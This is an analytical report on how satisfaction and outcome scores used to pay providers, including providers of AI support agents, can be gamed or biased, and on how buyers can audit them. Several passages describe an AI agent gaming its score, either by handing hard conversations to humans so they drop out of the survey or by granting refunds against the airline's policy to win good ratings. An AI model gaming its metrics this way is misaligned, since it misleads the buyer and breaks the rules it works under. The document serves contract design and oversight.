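About 45% of buyers encountered some attempt to influence them. Of those who completed the manufacturer's survey, 12% said they had raised their scores as a result and 3% said they had lowered them. The sample was not random, and people may not notice or admit that a salesperson swayed them, so the true effect could be larger.

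The most common tactic was an offer to fix the problem. Quirk's, a market-research magazine, points out that some people would call this good customer service. The customer does benefit if the dealer keeps the promise, but the manufacturer never learns that the problem occurred.

A larger study suggests that coaching is rarer and doesn't raise ratings. According to F&I and Showroom (2004), the research firm J.D. Power surveyed 97,000 car buyers about dealers' service departments. Only 6% said that a dealer had influenced their answers, and these customers gave substantially lower satisfaction scores than the others. Dealers may put the most effort into coaching customers they have already annoyed, so this difference doesn't show that coaching lowers scores.

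Dawn's *Resist temptation to ask customers for glowing reviews* (2014) reports an experiment in which participants who imagined a salesperson asking for a good evaluation rated their satisfaction at 6.82 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.23 for those who imagined no request. Such requests may therefore irritate customers and still raise the score that bonuses depend on, because a buyer who knows that a 9 will cost somebody a bonus can give a 10 while thinking less of the dealer.

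Reports of outright fraud are anecdotal. A Kia salesperson told Consumerist in 2007 that his dealer bribed customers with free petrol to hand over their blank surveys. Customers can also abuse the system. In CarPro's *The Almighty Car Dealership Customer Satisfaction Survey*, a former dealer recalls people who threatened a bad survey unless he gave them a free accessory. A passenger who knew that a rating was worth money to an airline's AI provider could similarly threaten a bad rating to get a refund.

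Call-centre work is closer to what an AI support agent does. A former Teleperformance employee who took billing calls for AT&T told the Los Angeles Times (2020) that fear of bad surveys was widespread at work. This is evidence that staff were under pressure, but not that they gamed the scores.

A contract can forbid the provider from asking for a particular score, mentioning that money depends on it, or offering anything in return. This is easier to enforce against an AI agent than against a salesperson, because the buyer can search every transcript for requests such as "please give me a 5". InMoment's *5 Ways to Guard Against Survey Manipulation*, written about car dealers, recommends giving manipulated surveys the lowest score, charging the dealer for the survey and withholding the bonus.

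A provider could raise its score by deleting an early notice that users will be surveyed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* describes roughly 20 studies in which people who expected to evaluate a product or service rated it lower nearly 90% of the time. The contract should therefore also specify when users learn about the survey.

### Ratings that rise without any pressure

Scores can also rise over time because users do not want to hurt the person they are rating. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs with a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Scores rose similarly in four other online marketplaces.

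Better work explains part of the increase in ratings. Filippas and colleagues separated this part from falling standards by training a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from written comments, then applying it to later reviews. The comments had become more favourable, but by much less than the stars. By this comparison, falling standards account for over half of the rise in ratings. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

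The platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave four or more stars in public.

After ten months the platform began to publish averages of these private scores, in batches that concealed who had given each rating. The scores started rising immediately, but the written comments changed little. Freelancers could not tell which employer to retaliate against, so employers were most likely trying not to harm the freelancers' prospects. Anonymity therefore doesn't prevent inflation if raters know that the score has consequences.

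Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation where dealings are less personal, as with restaurant reviews. Users may feel little sympathy for software, which would make the problem milder for AI agents. They may feel more sympathy if they think a low rating will hurt a human employee.

Rating inflation makes a fixed target easier to meet each year. The buyer can reduce the problem by comparing the agent's ratings with the ratings its own human staff receive in the same month, if both handle similar requests. It can also change the answer scale. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested a verbal scale made up mostly of degrees of praise, so that an employer could distinguish good work from excellent work without criticizing anyone. Ratings on this scale did not inflate during the test, whereas ratings on a new numeric scale on the same platform had risen by about 0.3 stars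 over a similar period. The test was short, and nobody's fee depended directly on the answers.

### Starting from a worse score

When a contract pays for improvement, a worse starting score helps the provider as much as a better final one. For example, a patient's score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire might usually be about 12 but move up or down by as much as 3 points from one fortnight to the next. If the patient scores 15 on joining ACCESS and 10 at the end, the 5-point fall meets the depression target, even though the patient's usual condition hasn't changed.

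Ratings can rise without better service even when the provider is honest. People often seek help when they feel worst, so their next score tends to be better whatever the treatment does, an effect called regression to the mean. A provider can increase the apparent improvement by taking the first score on a patient's worst day or encouraging patients to dwell on their symptoms. CMS allows an organisation 60 days after a patient joins to submit the first score, which must be no more than 15 days old. An organisation that asks several times during that period could submit the worst result.

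The ACCESS rules sometimes give an organisation that has enrolled someone for depression a reason to record slightly less anxiety at the start. A patient who starts at 10 on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire must fall to 6, while one who starts at 9 only has to stay below 10. An auditor could check whether unusually many patients start at 9 and unusually few at 10.

ACCESS has no results yet, so it can't show whether organisations do any of this. A buyer can guard against it by having an independent firm collect the starting score, or by averaging two readings taken on fixed dates. Both add cost, and the second reading also delays treatment or means more work for the patient. An untreated comparison group is better because it shows how much people improve without treatment.

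For a support agent, the safest baseline score is one measured before the provider started. A provider that runs the agent while the baseline is being measured has a reason to delay improvements until afterward.

### Measuring at a lucky moment

ACCESS accepts final scores for depression, anxiety and pain early, and for up to 60 days after the year ends, so an organisation has eight months to submit them. If a patient meets the target early, CMS keeps collecting quarterly scores, but only for audits and evaluation. If the patient relapses and enrols for a follow-on year, the target depends on a new starting score, so the organisation could be paid again for bringing the patient back to where they were before the relapse.

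The choice of when to measure can matter a lot. If an untreated patient has a 30% chance of meeting the targets by luck on any one reading, the chance of meeting them on at least one of three independent readings is 66% (1 − 0.7³).

One person's readings are correlated, since someone who is very depressed in March will probably still be depressed in May, so 66% is an upper limit. Suppose half of the patients have a 10% chance of passing each time and the other half have a 50% chance. The average for one reading is still 30%, but the chance of passing at least one of three falls to 57%. If a patient's three readings always agreed, the chance would stay at 30%.

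Early reporting has a legitimate use when a patient recovers by the seventh month and then stops answering messages. Without an early score, the provider would miss the target despite having helped the patient recover. A buyer could still allow early reporting but require a second good reading a month later. If the readings are independent, the chance of passing both by luck is 9%. The requirement would also make honest providers fail more often. If a patient who has really recovered passes any one reading 90% of the time, they would pass both only 81% of the time.

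Each month's satisfaction score comes from different users, so chance affects the scores more independently. A provider that meets its target by luck in half of all months would be paid 87.5% of the time if it could submit the best of three months. Fixing the measurement dates in advance removes this advantage and takes almost no effort.

### Pleasing users against their interests

A provider can also earn sincere high ratings by giving users something they like but should not have. The HCAHPS patient survey used to include questions about how often patients' pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did everything they could to help with the pain. Many American doctors argued that tying hospital payments to the answers encouraged opioid prescribing while overdose deaths were rising.

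Research gave this argument only weak support. *Hospital Prescribing of Opioids to Medicare Beneficiaries* (Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic, 2016) found slightly better pain scores at hospitals whose patients more often received opioids after discharge. Lee and colleagues (2017) found no relation between opioid prescriptions after surgery and pain scores at 47 Michigan hospitals. Neither study could show whether the payment had changed how doctors prescribed. Both also tested only part of the concern, because they counted prescriptions for use at home while the survey asked about pain in hospital.

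CMS said it knew of no studies linking the scores to prescribing. It still removed the pain questions from the payment formula, starting in October 2017, to avoid even the appearance of an incentive. It replaced them in the survey with questions about how staff talked about pain, then dropped those too in 2019. The decision was reasonable despite the weak evidence, because an addiction does far more harm than a slightly less informative survey.

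The problem extends beyond opioids. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) warns that surveys can't capture the technical quality of some services, and advises firms offering them to aim for solid ratings instead of perfect ones. A support agent that grants refunds against the airline's policy will please passengers, and their ratings won't reveal the mistake. The buyer can make the ratings bonus conditional on a monthly check finding few wrong refunds, but it then has to pay someone who knows the policy to do the checking.

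### What checking costs

An independent survey firm prevents a provider from altering answers or surveying only satisfied users, but it does much less to prevent coaching. Car manufacturers ran the surveys of their dealers' customers, and dealers still begged for high ratings. In the programme that Roberts and colleagues studied, a third party surveyed the patients, but the practices still decided whether the results counted.

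Calling users back can reveal false or coached ratings. In the running example, suppose 21 of the 700 good ratings are false. If the buyer speaks to 50 of those 700 users, chosen at random, it has a 79% chance of reaching at least one of the 21. If only half of users answer, the buyer needs about 100 calls to reach 50. At five minutes per call and $30 an hour, those calls cost $250 a month to protect a $2,000 bonus. One user who denies giving a 5 is weak evidence of fraud, so the buyer would need more calls before accusing anyone.

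Withholding the bonus is not enough to deter cheating. Without the false ratings, the provider would have received nothing. Cheating gives it a 21% chance of gaining $2,000, worth $420 on average, and it loses nothing if caught. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if a provider that is caught loses about $530 or more, for instance by having to pay for the surveys and the calls.

A gradual payment rule is a cheaper way to reduce the temptation to add false ratings. If the buyer paid $100 for each percentage point between 75% and 95%, the 21 false ratings would be worth about $260 instead of $2,000. But a provider at 80%, which could not reach the single threshold with a few false ratings, would gain a little from each one under the gradual rule.

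## How much do scores depend on who is enrolled and who answers?

A score can mislead even when nobody cheats, because it reflects only the people who started using the service, stayed with it and answered the survey. Who those people are can affect whether the provider gets paid. In the running example, 87.5% of answers were good and the provider earned its bonus, but the same answers could come from a month in which only 70% of users were satisfied. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences between users, such as age or the type of request, but not for users who stay silent because the service was bad.

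### Choosing whom to serve

In the early 1990s, Maine began to fund addiction-treatment programmes according to their results. Shen (2003) tested whether the programmes responded by taking easier clients. Using admission and discharge records from 1991 to 1995, Shen compared outpatients whose treatment the state paid for under the new contracts with outpatients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The share of state-funded clients classed as "most severe" fell by 7% after the contracts began, while the share among Medicaid clients rose by 2%. The fall remained after Shen controlled for other differences between clients.

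Some of the severe cases missing from Shen's outpatient figures may have received more suitable treatment elsewhere. *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting* (Lu, Ma and Yuan, 2003), which also used data from Maine, found that programmes referred clients elsewhere more often, and that this improved the match between the severity of the illness and the intensity of the treatment. It found no statistically significant increase in dumping, which means turning away clients who are costly or unlikely to do well. But an outpatient programme that refers its hardest cases elsewhere will report better results even if it treats the remaining clients no better than before.

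Maine later replaced these contracts with ones that combined a base payment with bonuses and penalties, and it reviewed results every quarter. *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system* (2018) found that the severity of clients' illness rose over time in programmes with and without the incentives, so the incentives had apparently not led programmes to restrict access. However, the incentives were meant to shorten waiting times and had not done so. Providers that barely respond to an incentive have little reason to select clients because of it, so the finding about access is only mildly reassuring.

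Evaluators often don't check for selection. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a review of 17 payment schemes, found that researchers had checked only eight of them for gaming or selection. One of the eight was in Delaware, which paid addiction programmes partly for filling their places. Programmes lost money on empty places, so they had less reason to turn difficult people away. More clients there took an active part in treatment, even though the clients seemed to be getting more severely ill.

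An AI support agent can change which users count toward its score by handing conversations over to human staff. Suppose an agent receives 8,000 simple requests and 2,000 complicated ones, and satisfies 90% of users with simple requests and 50% of users with complicated ones. Its score is 82%. If it hands over half of the complicated requests and the survey covers only the conversations it finishes itself, its score rises to 85.6% and meets an 85% target. Handing over is often right for the user, so a contract shouldn't forbid it. The buyer can include users who were handed over in the agent's score, but their ratings will then partly reflect the human staff's work.

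The buyer can also pay more for success with harder cases. Roland and Dudley describe a New York City programme that doubled the payment for controlling blood pressure in patients who were poor or had complicated medical problems. They prefer this to relying on statistical adjustment alone, because providers usually know more about their patients than the adjustment accounts for. Every report they know of providers selecting patients came from a scheme that already adjusted its scores.

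### Enrolling people at a bad moment

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad scores to improve without help, can produce a large part of the improvement that a contract pays for. Suppose the average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire in some population is 8, and the correlation between two readings from the same person is 0.7. If the average and the spread of scores stay the same, the expected second reading is:

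average + correlation × (first reading − average)

Someone who enrols with a score of 15 has an expected later score of 8 + 0.7 × (15 − 8) = 12.9 without any treatment. That is an improvement of 2.1 points, or 42% of the 5 points that Medicare's ACCESS model requires.

Across the whole population these changes cancel out, because people with unusually low scores tend to get worse. An entry threshold excludes them and keeps people whose scores are likely to fall. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5, people who score 10 or more average 13.3 at first and 11.7 later, while the population average stays the same. A provider that enrols only people at or above the threshold will therefore see an average improvement of 1.6 points even if it does nothing.

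ACCESS requires the same 5-point fall from everyone who starts at 10 or more. In this model, an untreated person's chance of meeting that target is about 11% from a starting score of 10, 21% from 15 and 35% from 20. Real patients with severe depression may be harder to treat than the model implies. CMS measures improvement from each patient's own starting score so that organisations have less reason to avoid the sickest patients. That aim is sensible, but the rule also rewards organisations for enrolling people whose scores are temporarily high.

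The threshold also affects the price. For a new patient who scores below 10 on both questionnaires, an organisation can earn at most the $90 follow-on payment instead of $180, and only if another provider referred them and they have a documented history of depression in the past 18 months. An organisation therefore has a reason to retest someone who scores 9. In the model above, a person whose usual score is 8 will reach 10 on about one reading in four.

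A buyer can make the same mistake with an AI agent by trying it first on the support queues that did worst last month. If the average queue has a satisfaction score of 80% and the correlation between months is 0.5, a queue that scored 70% should recover to 75% even if nothing changes. The buyer could measure how much of the recovery the agent caused by trying it on a random half of the bad queues and leaving the other half alone.

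### Losing the people who do badly

Suppose 100 people start treatment, 40 leave, and 33 of the remaining 60 improve. The success rate is 55% among those who stayed but 33% among everyone who started. Under a 50% threshold, the provider earns full payment only if the contract excludes the people who left.

ACCESS counts most of them as failures. This seems the better default, because otherwise a provider could raise its score by losing touch with people who were doing badly. It is harsh on the provider when someone leaves because they have recovered, which is one reason to set the threshold well below 100%.

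The ACCESS rules may still leave some early dropouts out of the calculation. If an organisation submits no starting score within 60 days of enrolling a patient, CMS removes the patient from its list. An organisation could wait several weeks before giving patients the first questionnaire, so that the least committed drop out before they count. It would presumably give up the fees for those patients, which limits the gain.

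The same thing can happen with software that people use repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 employees use an AI agent for IT problems, and 600 are satisfied. If 300 of the other 400 give up on the agent and phone a colleague instead, the next survey will cover only the remaining 700 users, and the score will rise from 60% to 86% because dissatisfied users left. A buyer can avoid this by surveying a fixed group of employees, including those who have stopped using the agent.

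### Silence in the running example

In the running example, 800 of 10,000 users answered, and 700 of them gave a 4 or 5. Suppose that 7,000 of the 10,000 users were satisfied and one in ten of them answered, giving 700 good ratings. Suppose also that one in thirty of the 3,000 dissatisfied users answered, giving 100 bad ratings. The score is then 700 out of 800, or 87.5%, so an agent that satisfied only 70% of its users meets an 85% target.

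The margin of error, about ±2.3 points, does not account for this, because it measures only chance variation and assumes every user is equally likely to answer. If both groups became twice as likely to answer, the buyer would have 1,600 answers and a margin of ±1.6 points, but the score would still be 87.5%.

Without any assumption about the silent users, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 99%, which is too wide a range to be useful. A better calculation assumes that satisfied users are *k* times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. If *q* is the share of good answers, the true share is:

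q / (q + k(1 − q))

| How likely satisfied users are to answer, compared with dissatisfied users | True share satisfied when the score is 87.5% |
|---|---|
| One third as likely | 95% |
| Half as likely | 93% |
| Equally likely | 87.5% |
| Twice as likely | 78% |
| Three times as likely | 70% |

Differences in who answers can bias a score in either direction. If the angriest users are the most eager to answer, the provider can fairly complain that its score is too low. In health care, the bias usually favours the provider. *Reliability of patient responses in pay for performance schemes* (Roland, Elliott and colleagues, 2009) reports that patients with better experiences are generally more likely to respond than otherwise similar patients with worse ones. Users of a support agent may behave differently, and the buyer can't tell from the answers alone whether they do.

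### When doctors' pay depended on a postal survey

In 2009 England's National Health Service tied £68 million of family doctors' pay to two GP Patient Survey questions about getting an urgent appointment and booking ahead. The survey firm Ipsos MORI posted questionnaires to about 5.7 million patients and sent up to two reminders. About 2.2 million answered, or 38.2%. Many doctors lost money and appealed, arguing that too few patients had been surveyed in some practices and that the low response rate had biased the results.

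The people who answered were not typical. Roland and colleagues found that the odds of answering were 5.54 times as high for patients in their seventies as for those aged 18 to 29. If 20% of the younger group answered, for example, about 58% of the older group would have. The odds were 41% lower for men than for women, and about half as high in the most deprived fifth of areas as in the least deprived.

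Unrepresentative answers make payments unfair only if they help some practices more than others. Roland and colleagues therefore checked whether practices with higher response rates also had higher scores, and found correlations of 0.34 for urgent appointments and 0.15 for booking ahead. After they adjusted for differences in the practices' populations, the correlations fell to 0.04 and −0.07, and they concluded that there was little evidence of systematic unfairness. The Department of Health, which ran the survey, funded the study.

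This result is some evidence that satisfied patients were not much more likely to answer. If they had been, practices with more of them should have had noticeably higher response rates even after adjustment. However, many other things affect response rates and could hide such a pattern. The test also compares practices with one another, so it would not reveal an error that raised every practice's score by the same amount. Such an error matters little when a payer ranks thousands of practices, but it could determine the payment in a contract with one provider and a fixed 85% target.

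Roland and colleagues did find that the NHS's 2009 change to the payment formula increased the effect of chance on doctors' pay, even though the survey itself was precise. For example, suppose payment rises evenly from nothing at a score of 70% to the full amount at 90%. With 160 answers and a true score of 80%, chance can easily move the score by six points, which is worth about 30% of the payment. If payment instead rose from 50% to 90%, the same six points would be worth 15%.

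Practices' scores on the wider pay scheme fell that year, which cost the average English practice about £1,800. Digital Health's *QoF income falls trigger survey row* (2009) reports that the fall was largely attributed to the changes in the patient-experience measures. Iacobucci reported in Pulse that the government had agreed to drop the two measures, and the payments for them, from April 2011. It had already stopped managing practices' performance on access as part of a wider cut in NHS targets. The two measures had carried 58.5 points, according to Iacobucci's report on the new contract. At £127.29 a point, they were worth up to about £7,400 a year to a typical practice.

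Roland and Dudley instead emphasize that low response rates and the difficulty of making survey results reliable enough for payment contributed to the decision. This seems inconsistent with the 2009 study, also led by Roland, which found the results highly reliable. The accounts are compatible if doctors' distrust of the survey made it easier for the government to drop a measure it no longer needed. Richard Vautrey, a negotiator for the doctors, told Pulse that they had had major concerns about using the survey for payment since it was created.

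Northern Ireland stopped its survey when the payments ended, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *GP patient surveys*. England kept its survey for other purposes, and about 34% of patients answered it in 2013–14. A survey may therefore be good enough to inform managers and patients but cause too many disputes when doctors' income depends on it.

### Missing questionnaires in hip and knee surgery

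Outcome questionnaires are harder to collect than a single survey because the payer needs two responses from each patient. Suppose an English hospital collects questionnaires from 50% of its patients before surgery, the tariff's minimum, and 80% of those patients return the second one. The hospital's result is then based on 40% of its patients.

If the 60% of patients who didn't answer gained only two points less on average than those who did, the hospital's true average gain would be 1.2 points below the reported one. That is slightly more than the standard deviation between English hospitals on the hip score, so missing answers could make an average hospital look clearly better than average.

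The hospital also has some control over who is missing. A patient may refuse the first questionnaire or fail to return the second, but staff may also never hand one out. They could deliberately skip a frail patient they expect to do badly. A minimum of 50% leaves room for this, and the payer can't easily distinguish it from ordinary disorganisation.

Medicare has a similar measure for American hospitals. Under a rule CMS adopted in 2022, a hospital must submit matching questionnaires from before surgery and about a year afterwards for at least half of its eligible hip and knee patients. A patient counts as substantially improved after gaining 22 points for a hip or 20 for a knee, on a 100-point scale. A hospital that submits too few questionnaires loses a quarter of its annual payment increase, but the penalty does not depend on how many patients improve.

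It makes sense to pay for complete data before paying for results, but a minimum response rate of 50% is still low. If half of a hospital's patients answer and 60% of those who answer have improved, the share of all its patients who have improved could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

### What adjustment and weighting can repair

Case-mix adjustment makes scores comparable when providers serve different people. Suppose two support agents each satisfy 90% of users who have forgotten a password and 70% of those with a billing dispute. If 80% of the first agent's users have forgotten a password, its score is 86%. If the second agent's users are split evenly between the two problems, its score is 80%. The agents are equally good, and recalculating both scores for an even mix gives each 80%.

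Regression is easier when there are many characteristics to adjust for, and CMS uses it for HCAHPS. It compares patients within the same hospital, so that a good hospital with many older patients doesn't make age look like a cause of high ratings. CMS adjusts separately for whether patients answered by post, phone or web, because people tend to give more favourable answers to an interviewer than on paper. Without that adjustment, a hospital could raise its score by switching to the phone.

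The safest characteristics to adjust for are those that the provider can't influence and that both parties can see before the conversation starts. Adjusting for conversation length would excuse an agent that takes 20 messages to answer a simple question. Adjusting for language is fair if speakers of some languages rate the same service lower, but it also excuses an agent that serves them worse.

Weighting addresses a different problem, that some kinds of users answer less often than others. The analyst estimates each user's probability of answering and weights each answer by one divided by that probability. If one in 25 users in a group responds, each answer from that group counts for 25 users.

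Suppose 5,000 people reach the agent through a mobile app and 5,000 through a website.

| | App | Website | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Response rate | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Answers | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Good answers | 540 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 680 (85%) |
| Weight of each answer | 8.33 | 25 | |
| Weighted good answers | 4,500 | 3,500 | 8,000 (80%) |

The unweighted score just reaches the 85% target, and the weighted score misses it by five points. Weighting also makes the score less precise. Because a few answers now count heavily, the 800 answers give only about as much precision as 600 equally weighted ones.

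According to *Extended opening hours and patient experience of general practice in England*, the English survey's 2013–14 results were weighted for age, gender, socio-economic status, practice, region and other factors, which made them nationally representative. CMS also weights answers in its hip and knee measure by the inverse of each patient's probability of responding. These methods assume that within each group, such as women in their thirties in a particular region, the people who answer resemble those who don't.

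That assumption fails if satisfaction itself affects who answers. In the running example, suppose the records show no relevant differences between the 10,000 users. The analyst estimates that each had an 8% chance of answering, so each answer counts for 12.5 users. The weighted result is 700 × 12.5 = 8,750 satisfied users, or 87.5% again. The correct weights are 10 for a satisfied user and 30 for a dissatisfied one, which would give 7,000 satisfied and 3,000 dissatisfied users. But to calculate these weights, the analyst would need to know how many of the users who didn't answer were satisfied.

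Case-mix adjustment fails for the same reason. It changes how much each answer counts but adds no information about people who didn't answer. Weighting can reduce the error if the records contain something closely related to satisfaction, such as whether the user came back with the same problem. It would eliminate the error only if satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same records were equally likely to answer.

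### How many answers does a comparison need?

A buyer comparing providers needs enough answers about each one, even if those answers are perfectly representative. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of variation in providers' scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. Roland and colleagues regard 70% as acceptable and 80–90% as preferable when pay depends on the result. The English survey reached 93.2% for urgent appointments, with an average of 160 answers per practice, and 95.0% for booking ahead, with an average of 134.

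The number of answers needed depends on how much providers differ. Let ρ be the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between providers, which statisticians call the intra-class correlation. To reach a reliability of R, each provider needs this many answers:

R/(1 − R) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

| ρ | Answers for 70% reliability | Answers for 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (booking ahead) | 17 | 64 |
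| 0.079 (urgent appointments) | 28 | 105 |
| 0.02 | 115 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 231 | 891 |

The 90% figures for the two English questions come from Roland and colleagues, who found that about 3% of practices had too few answers and recommended sending more questionnaires to their patients. Getting an appointment depends heavily on the practice, so ρ was fairly high. Competent AI agents that answer from the same help articles may differ much less, so a buyer could need several hundred survey answers for each agent to rank them.

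A buyer needs even more answers to compare one agent's score over time. It needs about 250 from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 900 per period, and a fall to 82% takes about 2,400. With 800 answers a month, the buyer in the running example would often miss a three-point decline.

Reliable scores can still be inaccurate. If dissatisfied users of every agent are a third as likely to answer as satisfied users, a large survey may rank the agents correctly but put all their scores far too high. Those scores could still be used in a contract that pays the best of several providers, but not in one that pays for reaching 85%.

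### Three ways to deal with silence

The strictest rule, which ACCESS uses, counts every missing answer as a failure. Under this rule, the provider gains nothing by keeping unhappy users away from the survey, but the score in the running example would fall to 7%. If the buyer lowered the target to match, the provider could double its score without improving the service, by sending more reminders to get twice as many satisfied users to answer.

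A minimum response rate is milder but helps little. Suppose the contract requires answers from 30% of users. If 37.5% of the 7,000 satisfied users and 12.5% of the 3,000 dissatisfied users answer, the provider gets 2,625 favorable answers out of 3,000. It meets the minimum, and its score is still 87.5%. The range of possible true values narrows only from 7–99% to 26–96%. Narrowing it to 79–89% would take a 90% response rate, which few support surveys will achieve. A minimum also encourages the provider to seek answers from the users most likely to be pleased.

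The third option is to take a small random sample and work hard to get answers from it. An independent firm could pick 400 of the 10,000 users at random, call them and pay $5 to each person who answers, whatever rating they give. If 70% of users are satisfied, the sample will contain about 280 satisfied users and 120 dissatisfied ones. Suppose 80% of the satisfied users and 70% of the dissatisfied users answer. The firm has 308 answers, of which 224, or 73%, are good. Even if all 92 people who didn't answer were satisfied, the score would be only 79%. Sampling error could add about four points, so the buyer can be fairly confident that the agent missed the 85% target.

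These 308 answers are much more informative than the original 800, but collecting them would cost $2,540. Payments to users would be $1,540, and contacting 400 people, at five minutes per call and $30 an hour, would add $1,000. The total is more than one month's $2,000 bonus, so a monthly check on this scale makes no sense.

A half-yearly check would cost about a fifth of the $12,000 in bonuses it protects. The firm could call about 67 users each month, soon after their conversations, and combine the results after six months. This would spread the cost and keep the provider from improving the agent only in the month of the check. The buyer could base the bonus on the random sample and use the ordinary monthly ratings to spot sudden problems.

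## What do users' reports add to technical metrics?

Users can say whether an explanation made sense to them or how much trouble a problem caused, and few logs record either. Users are much worse at judging whether the work was correct, safe or faster than the alternative. Most of the evidence consists of correlations, usually positive but weak, between ratings and other measures. A weak correlation can be interpreted in two opposite ways.

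### What a low correlation means

Suppose a buyer finds a correlation of only 0.2 between users' ratings and a technical metric, such as whether users come back with the same problem. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the ratings contain information that the metric lacks or are mostly noise.

The buyer can test whether users' ratings add anything to a technical metric by checking whether the two together predict an outcome it values better than the metric does alone. An airline might use repeat bookings as that outcome. *Examining the Business Case for Patient Experience*, a review of 40 American articles, covers similar outcomes in health care, including whether patients stay with a provider, complain or sue.

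Let t be the metric's correlation with repeat bookings, r the rating's correlation with them, and c the correlation between the rating and the metric. In a straight-line prediction, the metric alone explains t² of the variation in repeat bookings. Adding the rating explains a further:

(r − ct)² / (1 − c²)

| Rating and metric (c) | Metric and bookings (t) | Rating and bookings (r) | Explained by the metric alone | Added by the rating |
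|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25% | 11% |

In the first row, the rating predicts bookings only because of its small overlap with the metric, so it adds nothing. In the second, the overlap is the same, but the rating improves the prediction by more than a third. The third row shows that even a rating closely correlated with the metric can add a lot.

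A buyer can run a simpler version of this test. Of the 800 users who answered the survey in the running example, suppose 600 have logs with no sign of trouble. Of those 600, 540 gave a rating of 4 or 5 and 60 gave a lower one. If 90% of the first group and 75% of the second book again within a year, the ratings contain useful information that is not in the logs. If about 88% of both groups book again, the ratings add nothing for this purpose.

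A rating belongs in the payment formula only if it contains information about the provider's effort. It may not, because easygoing people may give high ratings and book again whatever the agent does. The buyer can check this by tracking bookings as well as ratings in the trial described earlier, with an improved agent in a random half of conversations.

### Patient experience and safety

Health researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether patients who report better experiences also get safer or more effective care. Doyle and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, reviewed 55 studies and concluded that these patients usually do. They counted 429 positive associations and 127 findings of no association.

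The link does not seem to arise only because some patients rate everything favourably. When researchers measured health objectively, 29 of 40 comparisons were positive, compared with 61 of 97 when patients rated their own health. There is also some evidence that the link is causal. In one meta-analysis in the review, the odds that patients followed their treatment were 1.62 times as high if their doctors had been trained in communication.

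However, a count of associations doesn't show how strong they are, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find none. There was also less evidence on safety than on effectiveness. In two studies, patients' accounts of harmful events matched their medical records. In another, clinicians judged only 2% of the errors patients reported to be real medical errors, and reclassified most of the rest as misunderstandings or as problems of behaviour or communication.

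A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It found 30 relevant studies published from 2000 to 2023, all about hospital and specialist care.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Better experience consistently went with better safety | 7 |
| Mixed, but mostly an association | 7 |
| Mixed, depending on the analysis | 5 |
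| Mixed, but mostly no association | 5 |
| No association | 6 |

King and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. They work for Picker, a charity that runs patient-experience surveys, so they had no obvious reason to play down the link. They also note that no study found worse experience alongside better safety, and infer that hospitals can pursue both together. That seems reasonable for hospitals as they now run, but the evidence doesn't show what would happen if a contract tied much more money to experience alone.

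Some of the weak results are probably due to noise. In one of the 30 studies, two single questions about experience had no significant relation to staff's views of safety, while a score that combined several questions was related to 12 of 15 items. In another, most individual questions had no significant link with harmful events, but scores for four of seven broader topics were lower when such events occurred. A buyer who finds no link using one survey question may find one by combining several.

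King and colleagues suggest that specific questions, such as those about communication, may detect safety problems better than an overall rating. All six studies that found no association used only overall ratings, which fits this idea, but so did five of the seven studies that found a consistent association. A study with ten specific questions also has ten chances to find an association, so it is less likely to report none.

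Both reviews counted simple associations, so they can't show whether patients' answers would improve a prediction that already used the hospital's own safety records, which is what matters for payment.

### A good experience of a failed operation

A study of surgery in England shows more clearly how large the link between experience and results is. Black, Varaganum and Hutchings (2014), in *Relationship between patient reported experience (PREMs) and patient reported outcomes (PROMs)*, studied 4,089 hip replacements, 4,501 knee replacements and 1,793 hernia repairs. Patients reported their health before the operation and three or six months after it, and their experience of care six weeks after it.

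The correlation between experience and improvement was 0.2 for hip and knee patients, so experience accounted for only about 4% of the variation in improvement. On a general health questionnaire, the correlation was 0.14 for knee patients and 0.1 for hip and hernia patients. A patient whose experience score was one standard deviation higher, about 1.5 points out of 10, improved by 2.2 more points on the 48-point hip questionnaire. That is well below the 8 points that Sabah and colleagues treat as the smallest change that matters to a hip patient.

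Patients who said their hip problem was "much better" after surgery rated their experience 8.8 out of 10 on average, while those who said it was "much worse" still rated it 6.9. A payer that rewarded experience alone would pay fairly well for operations that left patients worse off.

Experience was more closely related to complications. For hip patients, an experience score one standard deviation higher went with 28% lower odds of reporting a wound problem, bleeding, a urinary problem or a reaction to a drug. From the average complication rate of 31%, that would be a drop to about 24%, or a fall of about a fifth. Black and colleagues describe complications as about 30% less likely, but that figure refers to the odds rather than the probability.

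Even these modest links may not mean that better experience leads to better results. Surgeons who communicate badly may also operate badly. A patient who is recovering well may forgive a rude nurse, and a patient who knew what to expect may be happier with the same result from knee surgery. Trust in doctors and communication with them had the strongest association with improvement, which fits all three explanations.

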